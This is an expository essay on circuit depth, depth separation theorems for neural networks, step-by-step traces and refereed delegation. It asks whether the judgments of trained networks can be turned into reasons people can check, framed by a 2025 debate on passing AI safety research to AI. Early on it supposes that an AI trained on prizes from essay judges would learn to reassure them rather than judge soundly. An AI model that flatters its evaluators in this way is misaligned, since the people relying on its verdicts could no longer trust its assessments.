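# Shallow rewrites, step-by-step traces and human-meaningful reasons for a learned judgment

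## Three ways to write out a computation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training process tunes on examples. A trained network can grade an essay, flag a medical scan or pick the better of two arguments without giving reasons. Such an output is a learned judgment. The network still produces it by a definite procedure, a very long series of small arithmetic operations in which later ones use the results of earlier ones. Can someone turn that procedure into reasons that another person could check? Two fields bear on this question: computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how many steps a computation needs, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

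The question matters most when people can't check the answer itself. It came up in such a case in 2025, in the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* The post, by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, argued that developers could at some point hand the rest of safety research over to AI agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asked how anyone gets from "humans cannot tell which alignment arguments are good or bad" to justified trust in an AI's opinion of such arguments. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people want.) He imagined a foundation whose essay judges always give the prize to whoever reassures them. An AI that learns from those prizes would presumably learn to reassure.

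Clymer's answer was to build an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months, then have it build a simulator of the same researcher working for six months, which would build one for twelve, and so on up to decades. The three-month simulation might produce six months' worth of work by running many copies of itself and combining their output.

Another commenter replied that this could not work in general, in theory or in practice. The commenter wrote that many computations gain little from parallel work without exponential resources, which nobody will have. With such resources, "all binary circuits can be reduced to depth 2". If the copies instead work one after another, each can pass only a limited amount of information to the next. The commenter said these theoretical limits could be avoided by having each copy "emulate a single logic gate, or some comparably trivial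 thing", but thought this would also fail, because safety and interpretability do not carry over from the parts to the whole. In practice, the research organisation Ought had tried roughly this experiment years before, and by the commenter's account it had not worked at all.

Clymer granted that the ladder was probably "very suboptimal" and said he had meant it as an illustration. He did not respond to the point about circuits. In making that point, the commenter moved between three different ways of writing out a computation: flattening it into very few layers, spelling it out one tiny operation at a time, and putting it in a form whose soundness a person could judge. The resources needed for each are largely unrelated to those needed for the others.

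### Circuits, size and depth

A circuit is a computation drawn as simple operations wired together without loops. Each operation is a gate, which applies a fixed rule to one or more values and outputs the result. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. An XOR gate ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output.

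If gates are clerks, size is the total amount of work they do. Depth is how long the work takes with unlimited clerks, since each clerk waits only for the results his own step uses. In the 2025 exchange, the three-month limit on each simulated researcher acts as a limit on depth, and running more copies adds size.

A network processing one input is also a circuit. Its operations are mostly multiplications and additions, which a computer chip breaks down into gates acting on bits. A language model writes its answer piece by piece and runs the circuit once for each piece. Those runs, joined end to end, form one longer circuit that still has no loops.

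A shallow rewrite is a circuit or formula that gives the same output as the original on every input and whose depth stays within some small fixed number. Such a rewrite always exists, even at depth 2, provided that a single gate may take any number of inputs. The depth-2 formula has an AND for each input on which the answer is 1, which recognises exactly that input, and one big OR that joins the ANDs. (By convention, negations of input bits aren't counted.) With n input bits there are 2^n possible inputs, so the formula can be exponentially large, which is the drawback that the commenter had in mind.

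This recipe sometimes gives a much longer depth-2 formula than necessary, but not always. For the standard example, it takes only a few lines to prove that no much shorter depth-2 formula exists.

### The parity of thirty bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. We can write the parity of thirty bits as an OR of ANDs. Each AND, called a term, lists conditions such as "bit 1 is 1 and bit 2 is 0", and the formula outputs 1 when at least one term holds.

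If a term leaves out bit 17, then flipping that bit in an input where the term holds doesn't affect the term, so the formula outputs 1 both before and after the flip. But flipping any one bit changes the parity, so the formula is wrong on one of the two inputs. Every term therefore has to mention all thirty bits, which means it holds on exactly one input. Half of the 2^30 possible inputs have an odd number of ones, and each of those needs its own term, for a total of 2^29 = 536,870,912 terms. Someone reading one term per second would finish in about seventeen years. An AND of ORs would be just as long, because the same argument applies to the inputs with an even number of ones.

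The sensible way is to go along the string, keeping track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. With XOR gates this takes 29 steps. The first step combines the first two bits, and each later step combines the previous result with the next bit, up to the thirtieth.

A trace lists every gate's value on one input, in the order the gates are computed. For the four-bit input 1, 0, 1, 1, the trace has three lines.

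| Line | Rule | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bit 1 XOR bit 2 | 1 XOR 0 | 1 |
| 2 | line 1 XOR bit 3 | 1 XOR 1 | 0 |
| 3 | line 2 XOR bit 4 | 0 XOR 1 | 1 |

The final 1 is correct, since the string has three ones. To confirm line 2, a checker needs only the result of line 1, the third bit and the rule for XOR. This is a local check, which tests one line of a trace using only that line and the few lines it depends on. Every line has to be checked. If somebody had entered 1 as the result of line 2, line 3 would read "1 XOR 1" and give 0. The final answer would be wrong even though line 3 was computed correctly, and only the check on line 2 would catch the mistake.

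Each additional input bit adds one line to the trace and doubles the number of terms in the flat formula. For a hundred bits, the trace has 99 lines and the formula has about 6 × 10^29 terms. The trace is shorter because each line names a partial result that later lines can reuse, whereas a depth-2 formula has no way to store partial results.

Allowing XOR gates makes little difference to the comparison, even though XOR is itself parity on two bits. Four ordinary gates can replace one XOR gate (take the OR of the two bits, take their AND, negate the AND, and AND that with the OR), so 116 ordinary gates are enough to compute the parity of thirty bits.

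A stronger objection to the comparison is that the flat formula covers every possible input, while a trace covers only one. On any single input with odd parity, only one of the formula's 536,870,912 terms holds, and that term just copies out the whole input, which hardly counts as a reason. A trace of one run is the wrong kind of object for a global claim, meaning a claim about a network's behaviour on all inputs or on a whole distribution of them. The circuit itself covers all inputs, and for parity it has 29 gates, so it is a short and complete description of the function, though not a shallow one.

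The size of a rewrite also depends heavily on how shallow it has to be. Arranging the 29 XOR gates as a knockout tournament, pairing off bits and then pairing off results, reduces the depth from 29 to 5 without adding any gates. Even depth 3 is manageable if gates may take many inputs. The thirty bits can be split into six blocks of five. Writing "this block is odd" and "this block is even" as ANDs of ORs takes 16 ORs each, or 192 for all six blocks. There are 32 ways for an odd number of the six blocks to be odd, and each needs one AND over the relevant ORs. A final OR joins these ANDs, for a total of 225 gates, compared with half a billion at depth 2.

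*Log-depth linear-size ⊆ depth-3 subexponential-size* (Viola and Sundaram, 2009), lecture notes on complexity theory, presents a proof that a whole class of circuits can be rewritten at depth 3 with sub-exponential size, meaning a size that can still be very large but grows more slowly than a true exponential in the number of inputs. The class consists of circuits with two-input gates whose size grows in proportion to the number of inputs and whose depth grows only with its logarithm. The XOR tournament belongs to this class, so not every shallow rewrite is fully exponential. For parity at any fixed depth, however, the size still outgrows every polynomial, which is one of the results known as depth separation theorems.

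Without a limit on depth, the known lower bounds on circuit size are much weaker. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (Golovnev, Kulikov and Williams, 2018) reported that the best bounds for unrestricted circuits had stayed at around 3n for several decades, where n is the number of input bits. For thirty bits that is about ninety gates. These bounds apply to specific functions that can be written down explicitly. A counting argument shows that most functions need enormous circuits, but it doesn't identify any of those functions. The only known method of proof, gate elimination, fixes input bits one at a time and counts the gates that become redundant, and Golovnev and colleagues noted that it could never reach 5n. The exponential lower bounds for parity apply only to shallow circuits, so they don't show that an account with no limit on depth must be exponentially long.

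The theorem about depth 2 also doesn't establish the commenter's broader claim about parallel work, though that claim may well be right. Fitting six months of thought into three means halving the depth, which is a much weaker requirement than reducing it to 2. Most complexity theorists believe that some computations are inherently serial. But as of 2009, Viola and Sundaram still listed it as a major challenge to find even one explicit function that circuits of linear size and logarithmic depth can't compute.

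### From a checked line to a reason

Each line of the parity trace also has a meaning that people can understand. Line 2 of the four-bit example means "the first three bits contain an even number of ones", and somebody who has never heard of XOR can look at the bits and say whether that is right. A step whose content a person understands well enough to say whether it is right is a human-judgeable step. A chain of such steps that supports a conclusion is a human-judgeable argument. The trace became one through a rule for reading its values, in which a 1 on line k means that the first k + 1 bits contain an odd number of ones. A rule that assigns meanings in human terms to a network's internal values is an interpretation map.

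Suppose instead that someone trains a small network to compute parity, and that its trace contains the line 0.83 × 1 − 1.91 × 0 + 0.07 = 0.90. The local check is as easy as before, since it takes only a calculator. The 0.90 may stand for something that an interpretation map could identify, or it might have meaning only in combination with two hundred other values. Either way, a person who confirms the arithmetic learns nothing about why the network's answer should be right.

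This hardly matters for parity, because people have their own way to count ones, but it matters a great deal for a judgment such as "this argument for the safety of the next AI system is sound". People would want to see steps like "the argument assumes what it sets out to prove" or "this experiment could not have detected the failure in question". There is no guarantee that the network's trace contains such steps, however the trace is read, and the size of the circuit doesn't determine how many of them an argument would need.

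Flattening a deep computation can take exponentially many terms, but checkable reasons for its output need not be exponentially long. Parity, for example, has a 29-line trace. Being able to write a trace of manageable length doesn't show that reasons a human can judge are easy to give, because a list that anyone can check line by line is not necessarily an explanation. Traces are also manageable mainly for machines. A network with a billion weights may carry out some two billion operations for each piece of text it reads, and a person confirming one per second would need more than sixty years for a single piece. The commenter of 2025 did not confuse these three kinds of account. The commenter raised the exponential length of flattened computations, pointed out the way around it and then objected to that way on other grounds.

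There are four main views on what makes it hard to give checkable reasons for learned judgments. Some people think the obstacle is size, and cite the depth separation theorems as evidence that deep computations are hard to compress into anything short enough to read. Others think size is no obstacle in principle, because every computation can be checked step by step at a length proportional to the work it took. A third group accepts this but objects that the steps may mean nothing to a person, so a thousand correct lines may not add up to one reason or to any assurance that the whole is safe. A fourth group thinks nobody has to understand the steps, as long as a reliable machine checks every one and people understand the claim that the steps establish.

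## The view that size is the obstacle

People who think size is the obstacle start from the depth separation theorems. Each theorem shows that some function a small deep circuit can compute needs exponentially many gates in any circuit below a certain depth. If a network's judgment is such a function, and the reasons a person can state or take in are always shallow, then the reasons for that judgment would be too long to read in a lifetime. The theorems are solid, though they prove neither of these assumptions. Over the past decade, researchers have extended them from Boolean circuits to the kind of network that people train.

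### From parity to neural networks

At depth 2, computing the parity of n bits takes 2^(n−1) terms. In the 1980s, Johan Håstad's *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* proved a limit on how much extra layers can help. For large enough n, a circuit of depth k needs more than 2^(c·n^(1/(k−1))) gates to compute parity, where c is a constant between a hundredth and a tenth. The best known circuits come close to this, with about n·2^(n^(1/(k−1))) gates.

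The proof removes one layer at a time. It fixes most of the input bits at random, and the circuit must still compute parity (or its opposite) on the bits that remain. Fixing bits also simplifies the gates, so that with very high probability every AND of small ORs near the inputs can be rewritten as an OR of ANDs that are just as small. Two neighbouring layers then contain the same kind of gate and merge into one. Repeating this reduces the circuit to depth 2, where every term has to include every remaining bit.

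For a million bits, the depth-2 formula for parity has 2^999,999 terms, a number with about 300,000 digits. At depth 7, roughly a billion gates are enough. For every k, Håstad also gave other functions that have small circuits of depth k but need exponentially large ones at depth k − 1.

The standard gate in a neural network is the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) proved that for every k there is a network that no network with at most k layers can approximate unless its number of units is at least proportional to 2^k. The deep network has a number of layers proportional to k³ and a constant number of units in each. With k = 30, it has 54,008 layers and 81,012 units in all. A ReLU network with at most 30 layers would need more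 than a billion units to approximate it. With fewer, its output would be off by at least 1/64 on average, for a function that runs between 0 and 1.

### The tent-map proof

The proof idea behind Telgarsky's theorem uses the tent map, which takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 2x if x is at most 1/2, and 2 − 2x otherwise. Its graph rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, then falls in a straight line back to 0. Three ReLU units can compute it as ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)).

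Suppose the output goes into a second tent map. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the first output rises from 0 to 1, so the second output traces a full tent, which has two straight pieces. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, the first output falls from 1 to 0, so the second output traces the tent again in reverse, making four pieces in total. Each further map doubles the count, so L tent maps in a row give 2^L straight pieces and use only 3L units.

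A network with one hidden layer can't use this trick. Its output is a weighted sum of m ReLU units, each of which bends at one point, so the sum has at most m bends and m + 1 pieces. It therefore needs at least 2^L − 1 units to match 2^L pieces.

Adding layers can increase the number of straight pieces in a ReLU network's output, but only up to a bound. A sum of functions can bend only where one of them bends, so a sum of m functions with P pieces each has at most mP pieces. The ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, which at most doubles the number of pieces because a straight piece crosses zero at most once. Each layer of m units therefore multiplies the count by at most 2m, and l layers produce at most (2m)^l pieces, the bound given in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015). For a fixed number of layers, this bound is polynomial in the number of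 units per layer, but it grows exponentially as layers are added.

| Tent maps in a row (L) | Straight pieces | Units in the deep network | Units needed in one hidden layer | Units per layer needed with three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 45 | 32,767 | 16 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 90 | about 1.1 billion | 512 |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10^18 | 180 | about 1.2 × 10^18 | 524,288 |

This shows that a small shallow network can't reproduce the function exactly. It can't approximate it closely either. The tent maps label 2^L evenly spaced points 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A function with t pieces crosses the halfway line at most 2t − 1 times, so rounding its output to 0 or 1 splits the points into at most 2t runs, each with a single label. Because the correct labels alternate, at least a third of the labels in any run of three or more points are wrong.

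Amrami and Goldberg (2021), in *A Simple Geometric Proof for the Benefit of Depth in ReLU Networks*, compared this to children's paper-cutting. A sheet folded several times and cut once opens into an elaborate pattern, while without folding every edge needs its own cut. Their network separates the inside of a regular polygon from the outside, and each extra fold doubles the number of sides it can handle. They also called folding a form of "code reuse", because the later layers act on all the folded parts at once.

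### A single extra layer

The tent-map functions are very deep and extremely jagged. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2016) shows an exponential gap from a single extra layer. Its function takes d numbers as input and depends more or less only on the input's distance from the origin. A small three-layer network can express this function, but a two-layer network can't get beyond a certain accuracy unless its width (the number of units in a layer) is exponential in d.

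That function still oscillated and became steeper as d grew. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2024) shows that the separation between two and three layers does not depend on this jaggedness. The paper uses a function with a fixed limit on its steepness, inputs within distance 1 of the origin, and a constant required accuracy. A three-layer network of moderate size can approximate the function as closely as desired, while a two-layer network needs exponential width or exponentially large weights to get below a fixed error. The proof embeds a Boolean function related to parity in the unit ball and uses a known lower bound for circuits.

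*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) filled a gap in the theory beyond three layers by proving an exponential separation between every depth and the next. For inputs of dimension d, the network with k + 1 layers has width at most proportional to d⁴, while any k-layer network of width up to 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. With d = 100 and k = 10, that threshold is about 7 × 10^26 units.

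The construction places 2^d tiny copies of the hard function for the previous depth at scattered positions, chosen so that no flat surface touches more than d of them. Each unit in the first layer bends along a flat surface, so the bends of a narrow first layer miss most of the copies. On those copies the layer is linear and merges into the next one, which makes the network effectively one layer shallower, and the argument repeats. The construction requires all the inputs to lie exponentially far from the origin or, after rescaling, the function to be exponentially steep.

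### From circuits to a person's reasons

Applying these theorems to reasons requires a claim about people. Somebody who rejects a loan application may say that the income is low, the debts are high and the job is new. This is one AND over three conditions, and a policy built from such reasons is an OR of ANDs. Nelson Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, put the number of separate items people can hold in mind at about four. If a reason has to fit in working memory all at once, it can't be much more than a short list of conditions. Nobody could then state the reasons for a judgment that depends on thirty facts the way parity depends on thirty bits, except by listing hundreds of millions of cases.

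Adding people doesn't obviously help if they have little time. Håstad cited Stockmeyer and Vishkin's result that if a parallel computer with polynomially many processors and simple instructions can compute something in T steps, a polynomial-size circuit of depth proportional to T can too. Lower bounds for shallow circuits are therefore also lower bounds on parallel time, and such a computer can't compute parity in a fixed number of steps as inputs grow.

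The parity bound only slightly supports the doubts about Josh Clymer's ladder of simulated researchers. The time needed to compute parity grows very slowly with the number of bits, and the XOR tournament takes just twenty rounds for a million bits. The bound therefore doesn't rule out using parallel copies in place of years of one person's thought.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made a different argument from size, one that doesn't mention depth. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go. Any short list of rules leaves out a great deal, because the importance of the rules has a long tail, and centuries of instructional books haven't captured strong play. Lillicrap and Kording expected the same of networks that recognise objects or use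 language, since much of what such a network learns is a mass of particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. They concluded that we understand trained networks best through the short code that trains them, though they allowed that someone might yet find a compact description.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same argument in terms of file sizes. An advanced model takes up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory would be about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph were enough, the model could presumably have been far smaller. Safety problems also often arise in rare cases, so a summary that leaves those cases out can miss the problems.

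This seems right about summaries of everything a model does. But the length of a complete description doesn't grow exponentially with the model's size. A terabyte model can be completely described in about a terabyte, because its weights and a program to run them are already a complete description. The argument also concerns the model's whole behaviour, while someone who asks why the network marked down one essay doesn't need to know how it handles unrelated subjects.

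*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) is one attempt to turn the compression argument into theorems. It proves that an AI in a complex environment can't both perform well and have an explanation that is interpretable and completely faithful. It counts an explanation as interpretable only if it is short, because people can read and remember only so much. It measures the environment's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the question, averaged over questions. Up to small terms, the length of a faithful explanation plus a penalty for poor predictions can't be less than this average, because the explanation, together with a short code for correcting the AI's predictions, is itself a way to produce the answer.

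The inequality constrains explanations of learned judgments much less than the paper's conclusion suggests. The shortest program for an answer can't be much longer than the answer itself, because a program can simply print the answer. For a network that only outputs "sound" or "unsound", the complexity term is no more than a small constant, so the inequality allows a very short explanation. It is more restrictive for systems that generate images or long texts, but even for those, Suzuki and Wang recommended giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts that matter for the application.

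*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves the simpler result that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition of simplicity, because an explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be a shorter description of it. How much the difference matters depends on which inputs the explanation gets wrong, which the theorem doesn't specify.

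A network can also be small enough to read in full and still be hard to understand. Lillicrap and Kording reported that engineers couldn't readily compress networks for a standard image-recognition benchmark below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At one number per second, a person could read those in 28 hours, less time than many people spend on a long novel series, but would still have no idea how the network recognises a cat.

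### What flattening costs and what it buys

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Çağlar Aytekin, 2022) shows how to flatten a network into a single decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs. For a ReLU network, each unit becomes a test of whether its weighted sum is positive. The results of earlier tests determine whether each earlier unit passes its sum through or outputs zero, so the next test is a linear test on the raw input. At the end of each path, the output is a linear formula.

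The tree has as many levels as the network has units, but it can be read as a shallow rule in which each path is an AND of tests on the input and the whole tree is an OR of those paths. The number of paths can double with every unit, so thirty units give up to 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. Many paths may contain contradictory tests and can be pruned, which keeps some small networks manageable. Pruning doesn't always help, though. Thirty tent maps in a row have 2^30 straight pieces, and each leaf of the tree has only one linear formula, so the tree needs at least 2^30 leaves even after pruning. Combining trees doesn't avoid the problem, because Telgarsky's 2016 theorem shows that weighted sums of decision trees also need Ω(2^(k³)) nodes in total.

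Removing the lemmas from a mathematical proof can similarly make it much longer. Suppose that 0 has some property, and that whenever a number has it, so does the next number. To prove that 1,024 has the property, one can apply this rule 1,024 times. Or one can first prove the lemma that the property carries over from any number to the number two higher, use that lemma twice to prove one for steps of four, and so on up to steps of 1,024. This takes ten lemmas, each with two uses of the step before it, and one final application, or 21 uses in total. For 2^30, the proof with lemmas takes 61 uses, while the proof without them takes more than a billion.

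Logicians call the rule that allows lemmas "cut". In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that anything provable with cut in standard first-order logic can also be proved without it. George Boolos's *Don't Eliminate Cut* (1984) presents an inference that has a proof of about a page with cut, but whose proof without cut would be too long for anyone to finish within the lifetime of the universe. Every line of either proof is easy to check.

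Flattening makes some questions about all inputs quick to answer. Suppose a bank writes its lending policy as an OR of ANDs and wants to know whether the policy ever approves somebody with no income. It can check each term to see whether it is compatible with having no income. If the policy is an arbitrary circuit, no known method is fast in every case, because the question is then a version of satisfiability, the standard example of a hard search problem.

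*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Adnan Darwiche and Pierre Marquis, 2002) compared many ways of writing Boolean functions on this basis. Knowledge compilation means doing slow work once to put a function into a form that allows certain questions to be answered quickly. Forms that allow quick answers to more kinds of question tend to be longer. With an OR of ANDs, it is easy to tell whether any input gives 1, but hard to count such inputs or to tell whether all inputs give 1.

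Deep forms can also give quick answers. An ordered decision diagram tests the input bits in a fixed order, like a decision tree, but lets branches rejoin. For the parity of thirty bits it needs 59 test nodes: one for the first bit and two for each later bit, since the number of ones so far may be odd or even. The diagram is thirty levels deep, but it still allows fast counting of accepted inputs and fast comparison with other diagrams that use the same order. Some functions, such as the middle digit of a product of two binary numbers, need exponentially large diagrams in any order. So the need to answer global questions can justify using a special form despite its drawbacks, but it doesn't make the shallow form the natural one for expressing reasons.

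### Where the inference breaks

The theorems about exponential size apply to forms that can build on stored results for only a few layers. People's reasons don't usually take such a form. A court settles whether there was a contract, then relies on that finding for the rest of the judgment. A mathematician proves a lemma, names it and afterwards cites it by name without repeating the proof.

The argument from working memory rests on a confusion between two limits. Holding only a few items at a time restricts how much a single step can draw on, but not how many steps there are or how far each one builds on the last. For example, computing the parity of a million bits with a running count is a very deep computation but needs almost no memory.

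The same is true of many functions besides parity. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that any circuit of logarithmic depth with two-input gates can be replaced by a polynomially long list of simple instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and updates a memory that has only five possible states. A procedure with a tiny memory can therefore compute much more than a shallow formula of reasonable size, and people can also write down intermediate results. Limited memory seems to prevent people from taking in a long argument at a glance, which is a real loss, but that doesn't mean they can't check it.

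The theorems prove that hard functions exist, but not that trained networks compute them, which was the other supposition. After thirty tent maps, changing the input by about one part in a billion can move the output from 0 to 1, and an essay grader should not be that sensitive. Telgarsky himself described the population of such functions as "quite modest". Safran and colleagues wrote that known separations often involve "contrived settings", and cited work showing that the property that makes a function hard for shallow networks can also stop deep ones from learning it, even if they can represent it.

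There is also evidence in the opposite direction. According to Safran, Hsu and colleagues showed that if inputs are spread evenly over a cube and the function isn't too steep, a two-layer network of polynomial width can approximate it to any fixed accuracy. But real images and texts are far from evenly spread, and Safran, Reichman and Valiant show that a function with limited steepness can still be hard for a two-layer network to approximate when the inputs cluster in certain ways. So one can't assume that ordinary judgments have small flat forms, and the failure to reduce Go to a short list of rules suggests that some don't.

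Even the general theory has stalled for deeper networks. When the shallower network has at least four layers, proving a version of Safran's 2026 result with ordinary input sizes and limited steepness would settle decades-old open questions about circuits. Proving anything of this kind about one particular trained network is harder still, because nobody has written down its function except as its weights.

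## The view that every computation can be checked step by step

People who think size is no obstacle in principle see no reason to limit an account of a judgment to a few layers. A network reaches any judgment through a finite number of small operations, which someone can list in order and check one at a time.

### From a circuit to a list

A trace lists a circuit's gates in an order that puts each gate after every gate whose result it uses. Such an order always exists if the circuit has no loops. At least one gate uses only input bits, so it can go first. Its result then counts as an input, and the next gate can be chosen the same way. Each line of the trace gives one gate's rule, the numbers of the lines it uses and its result, so a circuit of size s gives s lines. With two-input gates, each line refers to at most two others, and even in a trace of a trillion lines a line number takes only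 40 bits.

Checking every line is enough to confirm the output. The first line uses only the input, so if it passes its local check, its result is right. If all the lines before a given line are right and that line passes, its result is right too, and so on to the end. A wrong output therefore means that at least one line fails its check. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* reviews ways to check work done on other people's machines, and the methods it surveys all rest on this fact.

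The 2025 commenter got around the circuit argument by having each simulated researcher emulate a single logic gate. This is the same construction, with a researcher assigned to each line.

### The Cook–Levin table

Most programs, unlike circuits, loop and overwrite their own memory. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently used a construction that turns any program with a time limit into something we can check locally. It starts from a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a small number of internal states. The construction writes out the whole tape as a new row after every step.

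Here is the table for a machine that computes the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1 by moving right and switching between the states "even" and "odd". The word in brackets is the machine's state, written in the cell where the head is.

| Steps taken | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (even) | 0 | 1 | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (odd) | 1 | 1 | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 (odd) | 1 | blank |
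| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (even) | blank |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | blank (odd) |

The head moves at most one cell per step, so the content of any cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. A checker can therefore go through the table looking at only a few cells at a time.

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials* (Wang, 2025) describes the logical formula that Cook and Levin's proof builds from the table. The formula joins four conditions with AND: every cell holds exactly one symbol, the first row contains the input, each row follows from the one before, and the machine ends by accepting. A machine that runs for n^k steps gets a table with n^k rows and n^k columns, so the formula's size grows with n^(2k). Most of the formula is redundant because only the cells near the head change from one row to the next, and more compact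 constructions give circuits not much larger than the number of steps. But even the larger formula is polynomial in size, so any program that finishes in reasonable time has a trace of reasonable length.

### What a name is worth

Grigori Tseitin had found a neater encoding for circuits in the 1960s. It gives the output of each gate a name, then adds a few short conditions that hold only if the named value is the right one. For a gate that computes y = a XOR b, four conditions are enough:

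- a or b or not-y
- a or not-b or y
- not-a or b or y
- not-a or not-b or not-y

Each of these is a clause, an OR of a few variables or their negations, and each rules out one wrong combination. The first fails only when a and b are both 0 and y is 1. The parity of thirty bits uses 29 XOR gates, so Tseitin's encoding takes 4 × 29 = 116 clauses of three items each, plus a single-item clause requiring the last value to be 1. Without names for the intermediate values, an AND of ORs for the same function needs 536,870,912 clauses of thirty items each.

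The short and long versions have the same depth. Both are ANDs of ORs, the depth-2 form for which the exponential lower bound holds, and they differ only in whether the formula may use names for intermediate results. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard construction that works with any number of names. The construction splits the bits into blocks and lets each name stand for the parity of all the blocks so far. For thirty bits it gives these numbers.

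| Names allowed | Clauses | Items in the longest clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 536,870,912 | 30 |
| 1 | 65,536 | 16 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 12 |
| 5 | 320 | 7 |
| 14 | 112 | 4 |
| 28 | 114 | 3 |

Adding one name, for "the first fifteen bits contain an odd number of ones", makes the formula about eight thousand times shorter. Emdin and colleagues proved that one name cannot shorten it much further. With s names and n bits, the number of clauses is at least proportional to (s + 1)/n × 2^(n/(s+1)). However many names are used, the formula needs at least 3n − 9 clauses, which is 81 here.

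However, the short formula can't compute parity from the thirty bits alone, because someone must also supply values for the names. The bits have odd parity exactly when some choice of those values makes every clause true. Trying all the choices brings back the blow-up. With five names there are 32 choices, and writing them all out gives exactly the depth-3 circuit of 225 gates described earlier. With 28 names there are 268 million choices.

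But whoever ran the computation already has the right values, because they are the lines of the trace. So the exponential length comes from a ban on naming an intermediate result and referring back to it. If this is allowed, the length of a checkable record is again proportional to the amount of computation.

### A record nobody could read

A check whose length is proportional to the computation can still be too long for a person to finish. In a dense network, which uses all its weights on every piece of text, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or part of a word). A model with a trillion weights therefore needs about 2 × 10^12 steps per token. At one step per second, checking a single token would take about 63,000 years, compared with sixty-odd years for a model with a billion weights. Checking an answer of a thousand tokens would take 63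 million years, and breaking each multiplication down into gates on bits would make the check even longer.

Giving the trace to a computer doesn't obviously help either. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* points out that a verifier can check a plain trace only by examining all of it, which is as much work as running the program again. Anyone with a trusted machine fast enough to do that could run the network on it instead.

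Random spot checks do not solve the problem either. A single wrong line can change the output, and a person who checks a million randomly chosen lines out of 2 × 10^12 has about a one in two million chance of finding it.

So the view requires a way to be sure that every line is correct while checking very few of them. One way is to give a second party an incentive to find any incorrect line.

### Settling a dispute at one line

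Suppose two parties run the same network on the same input and report different outputs. A referee with very little computing power wants to know who is right. Computer scientists call this arrangement refereed delegation. The referee can settle the dispute using a bisection game.

First, each party commits to its whole trace using a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows how to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The party fingerprints every line, then each pair of fingerprints, then each pair of those, until a single one is left at the top. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Sending the top fingerprint fixes every line without revealing any of them, and the party can later prove what a particular line was by supplying one fingerprint per level.

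Since the two traces differ, their top fingerprints differ. Each party now reveals the two fingerprints just below. If the left ones differ, the disagreement starts in the first half of the trace; otherwise, it starts in the second. The parties repeat this within that half until they reach the first line on which the traces differ. For 2 × 10^12 lines, 41 halvings are enough, because 2^41 is about 2.2 × 10^12. Both parties agree on every earlier line, including the ones that the disputed line uses, so the referee looks those up, does one addition or multiplication and sees who made the mistake. A person with a calculator could do the arithmetic, but checking the fingerprints takes a computer.

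Reitwiessner (2016), in *From Smart Contracts to Courts with not so Smart Judges*, described a version for ordinary programs on Ethereum, a blockchain on which computing is expensive. In this version, the parties commit to the machine's entire memory at each step. A program with t steps and s bytes of memory takes about log t + 2 log log s + 2 rounds (logarithms to base 2). He estimated 55 rounds for a computation that takes five seconds on an ordinary processor and uses five gigabytes. That seems to be a slip, because he took 20 billion steps to be about 2^43 when it is closer to 2^34. With the corrected figure, his formula gives about 46 rounds. He also proposed that each side put down a deposit and forfeit it if they lose, so that lying would rarely pay and almost nobody would have to play the game.

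The game even works for some computations whose full trace nobody could write down. Reitwiessner's example is a chess position in which one party says that White can force a win and the other denies it. The referee has them play it out and only checks that the moves are legal. For this to work, the honest party has to play perfect chess. Reitwiessner traced the idea to a theorem of Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. In his simplified version, a referee with N steps can settle anything a computer could work out with N memory cells and unlimited time.

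All this depends on at least one party being honest. If both parties collude or make the same mistake, there is no dispute to settle. *Verde* (2025), which adapts refereed delegation to machine learning, calls for a varied pool of parties who are unlikely to collude or to share faults, as they might if they rented the same data centre. An honest party must also be able to answer in time. Reitwiessner noted that a referee needs time limits to stop the loser from stalling, but that an attacker could then flood the network to make the honest reply late. He left that problem open.

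The commitments also matter because a dishonest party who could make up fingerprints during the game would agree with its opponent whenever the search was about to find its error.

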